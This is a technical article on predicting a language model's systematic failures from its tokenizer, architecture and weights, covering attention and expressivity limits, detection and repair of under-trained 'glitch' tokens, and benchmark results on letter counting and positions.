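# Predicting a model's structural blind spots from its architecture and tokenizer before deployment

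## What a structural blind spot is and what can be read before deployment

A structural blind spot is a systematic failure traceable to a large language model's design (how it splits text, encodes position and spreads attention, or how many layers it has). The failure recurs on every input of a certain shape, however many facts the model has learned. This differs from an error caused by a missing fact, such as when a model cannot give a town's population because its training text never mentioned the town.

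Engineers settle most of that design before training starts, so someone with the right files can try to predict where a model will fail before anyone relies on it.

### One sentence through a transformer

As an example, we can run the sentence "tiktoken is great!" through gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. The sentence is the worked example in OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), and the figures for the model come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

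The model receives the sentence "tiktoken is great!" as tokens, chunks of text that are often parts of words, rather than as eighteen characters. The program that cuts text into tokens is called a tokenizer. It is fixed, and engineers usually build it before they train the model. They usually use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the engineers want (201,088 entries for gpt-oss). To encode new text, the tokenizer sets special tokens aside, cuts the rest into rough words by a fixed pattern, and merges bytes inside each word, as *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) describes. With the vocabulary that gpt-oss extends, the example sentence becomes six tokens, "t", "ikt", "oken",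 " is", " great" and "!", which the model receives as the numbers 83, 8251, 2488, 382, 2212 and 0.

So letters merge at this stage. The procedure is reversible, as OpenAI points out in its notes to the software, so no text is lost. But the number 2488 doesn't show that its piece contains a "k"; the model has to learn that in training, if it does. The split is also rather arbitrary. An older OpenAI vocabulary cuts the same word into "t", "ik" and "token", which keeps the English word "token" intact. A Japanese birthday greeting of nine characters takes fourteen tokens in OpenAI's GPT-2 vocabulary, many of them only part of a character, and eight in the newer one.

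Each token number then selects a row of a table. This row is the token's embedding, the 2,880 numbers that represent the token inside the model. Training sets these numbers, and a token that hardly ever appeared in the training text, called an under-trained token, gets a poor embedding.

Next come the layers, 36 of them. In each layer the positions first exchange information through attention heads, 64 per layer. Within a head every position *i* has a query vector *q*, and every position *j* has a key *k* and a value *v*. The head scores each pair, turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax, and gives position *i* the weighted average of the values:

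score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) · v_j

Here *d* is the length of the key, 64 in gpt-oss. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the full formal version. A mask removes every pair in which *j* comes after *i*, so the model's computation at "oken" can never use " great".

Softmax spreads attention more thinly as the text grows, because the weights add up to one and every extra token takes a share. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others. It gets about 97% of the weight among six tokens, about 54% among 128, and about 0.1% among 131,072, the longest input gpt-oss accepts (its context window). To keep half the weight at that length, the token would need a lead of nearly 12 points. A head can learn to produce such a lead, but needing one makes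 long inputs a natural place to look for failures. Gpt-oss changes the formula slightly by adding a learned term to the denominator, which lets a head give almost no weight to any token.

Apart from the mask, attention takes no account of token order, so the model needs a positional encoding. The textbook version adds a position vector to each embedding, but gpt-oss uses RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. OpenAI then used a method called YaRN to extend the encoding to the full 131,072 tokens. In alternating layers, the heads cover a band of only 128 tokens, so information from further back has to arrive through the layers in between.

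Windows of this kind are common. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka counts 101 designs, of which 27 mix local layers with full attention. Another 15 pair attention with layers that keep a running summary instead of a record of every token, and 7 use related recurrent layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one such mix, with three summary layers for each full-attention layer. For every new token, a summary layer looks up what its state already holds under that token's key, writes in the difference between that and the new value, and lets older content decay. Because the state never grows, the layer must drop something at some length, though what it drops depends on training.

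After attention, each layer processes every position separately and passes the results to the next layer. The number of layers is the same for six tokens as for a hundred thousand, which limits how many sequential steps the model can take in a single pass. Theorists have used this limit to bound how many lookups a model can chain. Rounding also limits what a model can compute. With a fixed number of bits, an even attention weight of 1/*n* rounds to zero once *n* is large enough, so a head cannot average evenly over arbitrarily long text. Gpt-oss stores most of its parameters at 4.25 bits each, but a forecaster should not use that storage figure as the precision in these theorems, which concern all the arithmetic.

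After the final layer, the model computes a score for each vocabulary entry from the vector at the last position alone. Information computed at earlier positions affects these scores only if attention has carried it to that position. A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the input, and the model runs again, with no way to remove tokens it has already produced.

### Cannot, did not learn, does not

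A prediction that a model will miscount letters could rest on any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. *The design cannot express a solution.* No setting of the weights would work. Example: a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits cannot tell in one pass, for strings of every length, whether most of the digits are 1s.
2. *The design can express a solution, but training does not find it.* Example: exact letter counting needs only a stored count for each token and a sum, and a model may still leave training without a dependable version of either.
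3. *A given model fails in practice.* Example: GPT-4, shown 29 letters in 2023, answered that there were 30.

The example about 1s is a theorem. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results: transformers with constant precision recognize only languages in AC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority is provably not one of these. But the theorem is about inputs of unlimited length, and real models have a context window. It also depends on constant precision. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the upper bound becomes TC⁰, a larger class that contains majority. As of August 2026, nobody had shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of everything solvable in polynomial time, so many claims that transformers "cannot" do some harder task in one pass depend on a conjecture.

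Boman (2026) proves in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that the number of times a letter occurs in a text is the sum of its counts in each token. The letter "t" occurs once in "t", once in "ikt" and once in " great", which gives the correct total of three for the sentence. Because the vocabulary is finite, a finite table of letter counts for each token would be enough to count letters. Boman reports no experiments, and the proof does not show whether any trained model contains such a table. It does rule out the popular explanation that a model cannot count letters because the tokenizer has destroyed them.

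Even research papers sometimes confuse what a transformer cannot express with what it fails to learn. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* that transformers of constant depth cannot compute multi-digit addition. Yet adding two numbers is a standard example of a problem inside AC⁰, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers capture all of AC⁰ if their width may grow with the input. The experiments that Yuan and colleagues cite are good evidence that trained models have made errors on long sums, but this is evidence about learning and about particular models. The distinction matters in practice because better training data might help a model that failed to learn a task, but it will not help if the design cannot express the task. Some tools address this gap between expressing and learning, such as C-RASP, a small programming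 language for predicting which expressible tasks a transformer will extend to longer inputs.

### What a forecaster can get hold of

The evidence comes at rising cost.

| Evidence | Effort | Predictions it supports | For closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer files | Minutes on a laptop | How any string splits; which tasks need letters or digits that the split hides | Varies by company |
| Configuration: layers, heads, width, positional encoding, window, number format | Reading a short file | How far each layer reaches; how many steps fit in one pass; what is expressible | Mostly secret, apart from the context window |
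| Trained weights | A large download and suitable hardware | What this model learned: weak embeddings, what heads attend to, what its internal vectors encode | Secret |
| Limited test runs | Prompts, and a way to mark the answers | Whether a predicted failure occurs, and how often | Possible through the paid interface |

A forecast made from only the tokenizer and the configuration covers every model built to the same plan, including ones that nobody has trained yet. But neither file contains any trace of what training did, so forecasts from the configuration tend to be limited to claims that a task will be impossible or harder for the model. A forecast that also uses the weights applies to one particular model. Using the weights takes fairly little hardware for gpt-oss, whose larger version is a 60.8 GiB file that fits on one 80 GB graphics processor and whose smaller version runs with 16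 GB of memory. Test runs are the most direct evidence and the narrowest, so a forecaster who can run only a few does best to test inputs already identified as likely problems from the tokenizer, configuration or weights.

Configurations of open models are easy to find. Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* describes a gallery that links most of its entries to the public configuration file and lists context length, vocabulary size and attention type for each. Raschka marks missing data as missing instead of estimating it, which is a good habit for forecasters too.

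Closed models differ in how much outsiders can learn about their tokenizers. OpenAI publishes the vocabularies of models such as GPT-4o without releasing their weights, so anyone can make a tokenizer forecast for them. Anthropic discloses less. Its *Token counting* page documents a service that estimates the total number of tokens in a message but doesn't show where the cuts fall. In March 2026 the developer Schoemaker (2026), in *Anthropic Never Released Their Tokenizer. Here's What We Found Testing the Alternatives*, compared rebuilt tokenizers with those totals, which is about as far as an outsider can go. The totals do show when a tokenizer has changed. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 use a tokenizer that was introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 and produces roughly 30% more tokens than the previous one. The cuts must therefore fall in different places, and a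 spelling forecast made for an older Claude does not apply to these models.

### Forecasts, benchmarks and the deployed system

A benchmark measures how a finished model does on a fixed set of questions, and the average score can hide a total failure on a small class of inputs. To forecast a blind spot, an evaluator starts from the model's design, identifies a class of inputs in advance, and predicts what should and should not go wrong there. A failed forecast is informative because it shows that some step in the reasoning was wrong. Forecasting also helps evaluators decide which tests are worth running, which benchmarks do not. Benchmark designers often borrow questions from exams for people, and those questions are not especially likely to expose weaknesses that people do not share.

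A forecast needs to specify the setting as well as the model, because the same weights behave differently in different settings. Most current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Each written token goes back into the input, so later passes can build on it. According to Boman, later passes receive the tokens, not the characters on the screen. If the model writes "t, i, k, t, o, k, e, n" with each letter as its own token, the tokenizer's merging no longer prevents it from counting the letters. The model may still spell the word wrongly or never write the letters out.

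Kolaitis and Sengupta gather results showing that a chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input length does not raise the TC⁰ upper bound on what transformers can compute. With polynomially many steps and an idealized kind of attention, transformers can solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time. An impossibility proof for a single pass therefore doesn't predict what a model can do after writing ten thousand tokens. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2 Pro (both since superseded) on very hard mathematics to intrinsic difficulty in discrete reasoning, but the single-pass bounds don't apply to these models because they reason at length before answering.

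OpenAI's figures for gpt-oss-120b show how large the effect is. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 50.4% at its low reasoning setting and 92.5% at its high one, with the same weights. With tools, such as a program that runs Python code, it reached 97.9%. Tools do not always improve results, though. At low reasoning, the smaller gpt-oss-20b had a competitive-programming rating of 1366 without a terminal and 1251 with one.

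Forecasts about the bare model are still useful. Each token in a chain of thought comes from a single forward pass and is subject to its limits, and many products use little or no written reasoning to save time and money. But a forecast about a deployed system can be checked only if it specifies the reasoning setting, the tools and the output limit.

### Predicting from the training objective

In an earlier attempt at forecasting, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked what a system would be like if it were trained to predict the next word of Internet text. They name three pressures on any such system: the training task, the training text and the architecture. They compare these to pressures on the human body. People get back pain because they walk upright on a frame that evolved for four legs, they have a harmful taste for fat because they evolved where fat was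 scarce, and they have a blind spot in each eye because the optic nerve leaves the retina there. Only the blind spot comes from architecture, and the paper's main experiments concern the other two pressures.

The central prediction is that a model will do worse when the right answer is an unlikely string of words. This follows from Bayes' rule, under which the most probable output for an input is the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). In a task with one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, P(input | output) should be enough to determine the output. But a trained model estimates it imperfectly, so several candidates remain plausible, and P(output) favors those that look like ordinary text.

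GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shift cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. McCoy and colleagues matched their substitute words for length in letters and in tokens, so the tokenizer is unlikely to explain the gap. They claim only that some inputs are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible. After fifteen wrong answers, they asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

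None of this could be predicted from a tokenizer file or a configuration, because two models with identical designs, trained on different text, would assign low probability to different sentences. Reasoning training reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 scored 92% on the cipher for the likeliest answers and 47% for the least likely. Token use sometimes differed even when accuracy was near its maximum. For example, o1 formed acronyms from first letters and from second letters almost perfectly, but used far more tokens on the second-letter kind, which is rarer in ordinary text.

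Anyone forecasting blind spots from a model's design has to rule out the training text as another explanation for errors. GPT-4 answered 30 when asked to count a row of 29 letters. The tokenizer may have caused this error, but 30 is also much more common than 29 in ordinary text, and GPT-4 answered correctly when the row had 30 letters. A test of a tokenizer forecast has to use answers that are about equally common, or it will attribute errors that come from the training text to the tokenizer.

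## Finding vocabulary entries the model barely learned

Under-trained tokens usually come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. Engineers often build the tokenizer from a smaller sample, which they may have gathered and filtered differently. A string that is frequent in that sample gets a vocabulary entry even if it rarely or never appears in the model's training text. If a user types such a token, the model may return a different word, an invented meaning or an endless loop. People call tokens that cause this "glitch tokens".

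A single file can put a useless token in the vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens of StarCoder2, a code model with public tokenizer data, to one document, an example of how long a Java variable name can be that repeats misspelled placeholder Latin. BPE also keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. To build " TheNitromeFan", a username in the GPT-2 vocabulary, it first had to build " TheNitrome". Both stay in the vocabulary, but the tokenizer merges the shorter one into the longer one, so the shorter one almost never appears by itself.

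The best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", comes from the same vocabulary. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described a group of tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat when asked. These tokens' embeddings lay close to the average of all embeddings, as Miyashita recounts in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026). A transformer's design allows it to learn such tokens, but training never supplied the examples, so a forecast needs some evidence of what training did.

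### Ranking the vocabulary from the weights

Land and Bartolo's procedure for finding these tokens has three stages, and the first needs only the tokenizer. They convert each token to text and tokenize that text. If the result is different from the original token, ordinary text can never produce the original, and they label it unreachable. They also set aside tokens that hold only some of a character's bytes, because these do not convert to text. Unreachable tokens usually indicate a configuration mistake. In Cohere's Command R, more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens were unreachable.

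Even this simple check can mislead. It marked over 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks as unreachable in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, although the model had seen many of them in training. This happened partly because an update to the tokenizer software had changed how it splits text.

The second stage ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained they look. A model has an input table of the embeddings it reads and an output table with one row per token for scoring the next token. Some models use a single table for both, an arrangement called tied embeddings.

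For models with two tables, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the norm (length) of their input rows. Training fits an input row to the data only when its token occurs in the text. Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If a token never occurs, its row only shrinks, so it ends up near zero.

This doesn't work for tied embeddings, because training changes the output rows at every step, whichever tokens occur. But it changes the rows of unused tokens in a recognizable way. Suppose the model's final vector is *h* and it gives token *i* the probability *p_i*. The standard training rule then changes the output row *E_i* by

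ΔE_i = −η · (p_i − y_i) · h

where *η* is the learning rate and *y_i* is 1 if token *i* was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, *y_i* is always 0, so every update pushes its row away from *h*. All such tokens get pushed away from much the same average vector and end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore take some tokens *t_ref* that they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders or byte values that never occur in valid text, and average their output rows:

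u_ref = (1 / |t_ref|) · Σ_{i in t_ref} E_i

They then compute each token's cosine distance from that average:

C_i = 1 − (E_i · u_ref) / (‖E_i‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A distance near 0 means a token's row points in nearly the same direction as the rows of the unused tokens. Land and Bartolo call the reasoning behind this a working hypothesis, and someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand.

In the third stage, Land and Bartolo prompt the model with the most suspicious 2% of tokens. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, then gives a long run of examples. Another asks what the token's string means, in a dialogue where the assistant starts each answer by repeating the term. The last just repeats the string. A normal token is almost certain to come next in all of these prompts. They take the highest probability the model gives the token in any of its first three output positions,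 across all the prompts, and confirm the token as under-trained if that probability is below 1%.

Testing with prompts produces both false positives and false negatives. Jamba gives its own start-of-text marker a probability of about 10⁻⁸ because it only reads the marker and never has to write it, although its weights show that the marker appeared in training. The 1% threshold for classifying a token as barely learned is also strict, and some tokens that pass the test still cause trouble in ordinary use.

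### How much the shortlist misses

OLMo's developers could supply counts of how often each token occurred in training, which few developers publish, so Land and Bartolo checked their method there. All their ranking scores tracked these counts closely, over the whole range from tokens the model never saw to the most common ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens instead of only the top 2%. The full run confirmed 191 tokens, and the 993 on the shortlist included 175 of them:

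recall = 175 / 191 ≈ 92%

Prompting only the 993 tokens shortlisted from the weights takes a fiftieth of the prompting and finds 175 of the 191 tokens that fail, or 92%. A random selection of 993 tokens would have contained about four of them. But 818 of the shortlisted tokens passed, so the ranking is a good way to choose what to test but a poor basis for declaring a token broken without a test. The 92% also comes from one model, and it measures agreement with the prompts, so it leaves out any troublesome token that the prompts themselves miss.

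### One tokenizer, several models

Several groups have trained models with a tokenizer that someone else built, which makes it possible to compare models that share one. In Land and Bartolo's counts, these models differ substantially in their number of confirmed tokens, so the tokenizer files alone don't determine which tokens fail.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
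| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 | 999 |

(OLMo has 178 here and 175 above because the total varies slightly with the ranking score; the five that Land and Bartolo compared gave between 175 and 179.)

The GPT-NeoX tokenizer, GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia were all trained on The Pile, a public text collection. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other data, and it has almost 13 times as many confirmed tokens as Pythia, many of them odd runs of punctuation. The models also differ in other ways, including how they apply weight decay, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the data. But the GPT-2 tokenizer shows the same pattern, with fewer failures in OpenAI's models than in GPT-J and Phi-2, which other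 groups trained. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2.

The number of barely learned tokens can differ between models in the same family. Google's Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed cases and Gemma 7B had 800, though they share a vocabulary. A larger model doesn't always have fewer, since Llama 2 had 20 at 7 billion parameters and 32 at 70 billion.

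The tokenizer files alone give a list of candidates, and finding out which ones fail requires inspecting the weights or running the model. The candidates are still useful for a closed model. Alibaba's Qwen extends a vocabulary that OpenAI published, so Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's models on tokens that had failed in Qwen. They put the tokens in a Python list of "passwords" and asked the models to reformat it without changing anything. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o got many of them wrong. For Anthropic's models, they had only a tokenizer for Claude 2, from which they picked long tokens that were fragments of even longer ones. Some of these failed in Claude 2.1 and none in Claude 3, which apparently had a new tokenizer.

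### When the weights mislead

Whether ranking by norm works depends on the training recipe. The first version of OLMo applied no weight decay to its embeddings, so unused rows did not shrink and could not be identified by their norm. Land and Bartolo had to use the output table instead for that model.

Gpt-oss shows a different problem, because a search that starts from the shortest embeddings would reach many of its strange-looking tokens last. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the norm of every embedding and found about 936 very short ones. Nearly all belonged to reserved entries and to bytes that hardly occur in valid text, which nobody would type by accident. Many of the tokens that looked strange, such as Chinese spam phrases, advertisements for adult websites and a few words of Abkhaz, had unusually long embeddings. Finke suggests that the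 model saw some of these a few times, which is enough to change the embedding but perhaps not enough to learn the token, and leaves open why the embeddings are so long.

At least one of these odd tokens causes failures. GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, so Finke could pick a suspicious token from the open model and test it on the closed one. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word for "people". It had apparently learned roughly what the token meant but not how to reproduce it.

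Miyashita looks only at the output table, *W*, and never runs the model. The method splits *W* into independent directions with a standard factorization, W = U S Vᵀ, where *S* gives the strength of each direction and *U* gives each token's share in it. The Weighted Projection Score of a token *v* is

WPS(v) = Σ_k S_k · |U_vk|

Tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average become candidates. The score is the sum of the absolute coordinates of the token's row after a rotation, so it is mostly another measure of the row's length. The cosine distance compares only direction.

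In gpt-oss-120b this flagged 9,819 tokens, or 4.88% of the vocabulary. They include a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch, and a cluster of lottery and gambling spam. In Finke's search, similar strings stood out because they had long input rows, so it seems wise to check both tables. Miyashita has not measured how many of the flagged tokens fail or how many failures the score misses. Many flagged tokens are probably harmless, since in Gemma-2-2B the lowest scores went mainly to single ASCII characters and control codes, which look like duplicate entries.

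### A broader test and a much higher rate

Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as barely learned. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) reported 17.17% for Llama-3.1-8B (22,026 tokens) and 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B (29,451 tokens). The newer figures are higher because they come from a different test, not because tokenizers became much worse in two years.

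Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it character by character, and count its characters. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. But a model can miscount the letters in a token it was well trained on, as often happens with ordinary words, so this definition includes many tokens that are not under-trained in the earlier sense.

Spelling and counting explain only part of the gap. On repetition alone, 11,733 tokens still fail in Llama-3.1-8B (about 9% of its vocabulary) and 16,884 in Qwen3.8-27B (about 7%). Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens (0.4%) in Llama 3 8B, an earlier model with a vocabulary of the same size. They prompted only the top 2%, which limits their count, but the full run on OLMo added just 16 tokens, so the limit probably matters little.

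The pass mark probably matters more. Land and Bartolo pass a token if the model gives it at least a 1% probability in a prompt full of repetitions. Tang and colleagues make a bare request and require the answer to match byte for byte. A token that the model would reproduce one time in three passes Land and Bartolo's test but is likely to fail Tang and colleagues' test. A reply that only drops a leading space presumably fails the latter too, though Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop such spaces even with normal tokens. Land and Bartolo also left out fragments of characters, which Tang and colleagues include.

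The narrower figure is the better estimate of how many tokens a model barely learned, while the broader one describes how often it mishandles a token's text. A forecast that quotes either figure should also state which test produced it.

### Repairing the tokens and preventing them

Tang and colleagues first tried to repair glitch tokens by deleting the merge rules that create them, so that the tokenizer would split the text into smaller pieces the model had learned. This raised the glitch rate, because some normal tokens depend on the same rules. For example, Qwen's tokenizer uses the glitch token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three pieces, and the model fails on a word it used to handle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deletions repaired about 8,100 glitch tokens but broke about 10,300 normal ones, which raised the glitch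 rate from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

GlitchPatch runs the tokenizer as usual, then replaces each known glitch token with a sequence of other tokens that represents exactly the same bytes. The merge rules don't change, and whole words such as "Infrastructure" keep their single token. Choosing the replacement sequence is difficult because splitting each glitch token at its last merge, or always splitting it into single characters, fixes at most about half of them.

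To choose, Tang and colleagues list the ways of covering the token's bytes with normal tokens, use a cheap score to pick up to eight candidates, and run these through twelve prompts about repetition, spelling and length. Each candidate sequence *p* for a glitch token *g* gets a score:

U(g, p) = N_fix / m − κ · N_reg / m₊ − λ · Δ / B

Here *m* is the number of prompts (12), *N_fix* is how many the model failed before and now passes, *m₊* is how many it passed before, and *N_reg* is how many of those it now fails. *Δ* is the number of extra tokens, up to a limit *B* of 8. Because *κ* is 2, each newly failed prompt lowers the score at least twice as much as each newly passed prompt raises it. Length matters little because *λ* is only 0.02. The winner must also pass some separate prompts before it goes into the lookup table.

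Across ten models, this method repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and cut the mean glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best competing method, which trains a small extra component inside the model, repaired 70.73%. Normal tokens did not get worse, because the software never changes them. The method cannot repair 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, because they are single bytes or short pieces with no alternative split.

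The prompts used to select a replacement resemble those used to test it, so the 85.10% may be too high. The gain was smaller but still large on separate tasks. Tang and colleagues sampled glitch tokens in five models, asked questions about things named with those tokens, had the models copy sentences containing them, and used them as names in code. GlitchPatch raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. In standard benchmarks, only 489 items across the ten models contained a token that GlitchPatch replaces, and the outcome changed on seven of them.

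A successful repair is also good evidence that the original token caused the failure, because the weights and the text stay the same and only the split into tokens changes. This evidence is more direct than a correlation between embeddings and behavior.

Engineers can also avoid many of these tokens when they build the tokenizer. Ordinary BPE counts a pair as frequent even if all the occurrences come from one project. For code, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, multiply the frequency *F* by two other quantities:

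priority = F · log R · L

*R* is the number of code repositories that contain the pair and *L* is the number of programming languages. A pair from a single repository gets a priority of zero, because log 1 = 0. The researchers trained small models of 100 million parameters and applied Land and Bartolo's prompts to the 646 most suspicious tokens in each. The prompts confirmed that 640 of these tokens were barely learned with ordinary BPE, compared with 44 with the new rule. Since 640 is nearly the whole shortlist, the ordinary tokenizer probably had more bad tokens outside it. The new rule also improved compression slightly. The experiments cover only code, and nobody has shown the same effect in a large model.

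A forecaster could use the same counts to flag likely under-trained tokens before any model exists. In the ordinary tokenizer, most merges that came from unusually few repositories became under-trained tokens, such as "PHPFHIR", which occurs in a single PHP project. The counts miss fragments of common words, such as "verride" from "override", which end up under-trained even though they appear in many repositories. The forecaster would also need the tokenizer's training text, which companies seldom publish.

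### Claims about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, and cite a web post for each. Finke's post supports the claim about GPT-5 by showing a specific token, a simple request and the model's wrong answer. The evidence for the two newer models is much weaker.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that the phrase "see the below", followed by a dash on a new line, can make Claude Opus 5 write text that reads like the rest of somebody's prompt. A rare vocabulary entry is an unlikely cause, because the words are common and variants such as "see the math proof below" also work. Hruss suggests that the model takes the user's turn to be unfinished and completes it. Replication was uneven: one commenter got the effect about 70% of the time, and another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded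 through the API. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes 649 messages sent to study a related trigger, a row of spaced dashes, and points to the same explanation. The behavior seems to be real, but neither post identifies an under-trained token.

The source cited for glitch tokens in GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an "infinite token repetition loop". Glitch tokens can cause loops, as Land and Bartolo saw in older OpenAI models, but models also loop for other reasons, so a loop alone does not identify a faulty token. GPT-6 quite possibly has glitch tokens, since many earlier models did, but this report is hardly evidence of them.

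The open models from 2026 are better evidence that the problem persists. When Qwen3.8-27B could not repeat a token, splitting the same text differently fixed the failure in 85% of cases. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, the figure was 88%. Outsiders usually cannot run that experiment on GPT-6 or Claude, because the companies' interfaces accept only text and split it into tokens automatically.

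## Predicting spelling, counting and arithmetic errors from the tokenizer

"How many r's are in strawberry?" is probably the best-known test of whether a language model knows how words are spelled, and chatbots became notorious for getting it wrong. People often blame the tokenizer, which splits words into pieces. For example, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, receives "verisimilarly" as "ver", "isim" and "ilarly".

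By Boman's proof, a model can still get the number of i's by adding up those in each token:

number of i's = 0 + 2 + 1 = 3

The same method gives the length of the word, 3 + 4 + 6 = 13. It also gives the position of a letter, with more work. Counting from zero, as programmers do, the first "l" is at

position = (length of earlier tokens) + (place inside its own token) = (3 + 4) + 1 = 8

A transformer can express all three tasks for words of ordinary length, so a forecast has to be about what the model learned in training. Finding a letter's position should be harder than counting letters, because counting requires only the number of i's in each token. To find a position, the model has to pick the right token and use both the order of the letters inside it and the length of every token before it.

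Even small models seem to learn a good deal about letter counts. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained simple linear classifiers to read letter counts from the internal vectors of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In most layers, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on words outside their training data. But when the models completed sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. The Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered 1 regardless of the word, and the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer.

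This shows that a model can give a wrong count even when information about the letters has reached its internal vectors, which nobody could learn from the tokenizer files. It doesn't prove that these models count, because a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

### Counting letters and finding them

*CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested whether the way a tokenizer splits a word predicts errors. It sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a public text collection, spread evenly across lengths, and built four kinds of question from them. It tested seven models with public tokenizers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-7B. The prompt told the models to reply with only a number, so that they could not spell the word out first.

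| Task | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

As expected, positions were much harder than counts. The strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks.

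Uzan and Pinter then measured how strongly correct answers correlate with properties of the word and its tokens. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and a negative one means accuracy falls as the property grows. Each cell below gives the average for the seven models, then the figure for GPT-4o.

| Property | Count a letter | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.06 | −0.04 / 0.02 |
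| Number of letters in the word | −0.21 / −0.10 | −0.19 / −0.14 | −0.19 / −0.18 |
| The correct answer itself | −0.31 / −0.34 | −0.31 / −0.17 | 0.07 / −0.13 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | does not apply | −0.23 / −0.25 | −0.15 / −0.26 |

The number of tokens in a word hardly predicts whether a model will miscount a letter in it. The number of times the letter occurs is a better predictor, so a forecaster would do better to look for words that contain the same letter three or four times than for words that split into many tokens.

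The tokenizer helps predict errors about letter positions. GPT-4o made more errors when the letter was inside a long token, and token length predicted its errors better than any other property that Uzan and Pinter measured. Longer words tend to contain longer tokens, but word length can't fully explain the effect because it correlates less strongly with whether GPT-4o was right. The correlation between token length and correct answers is still modest, at −0.25, and accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

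A guessing habit can distort such figures, as in the weaker models. When asked for a letter's last position in a word, models tended to answer with too high a number. That guess is right more often when the letter is near the end, and for GPT-3.5-turbo the correlation between accuracy and how late in the word the letter occurs was +0.47. Someone who saw only this figure might conclude that the model reads the ends of words well.

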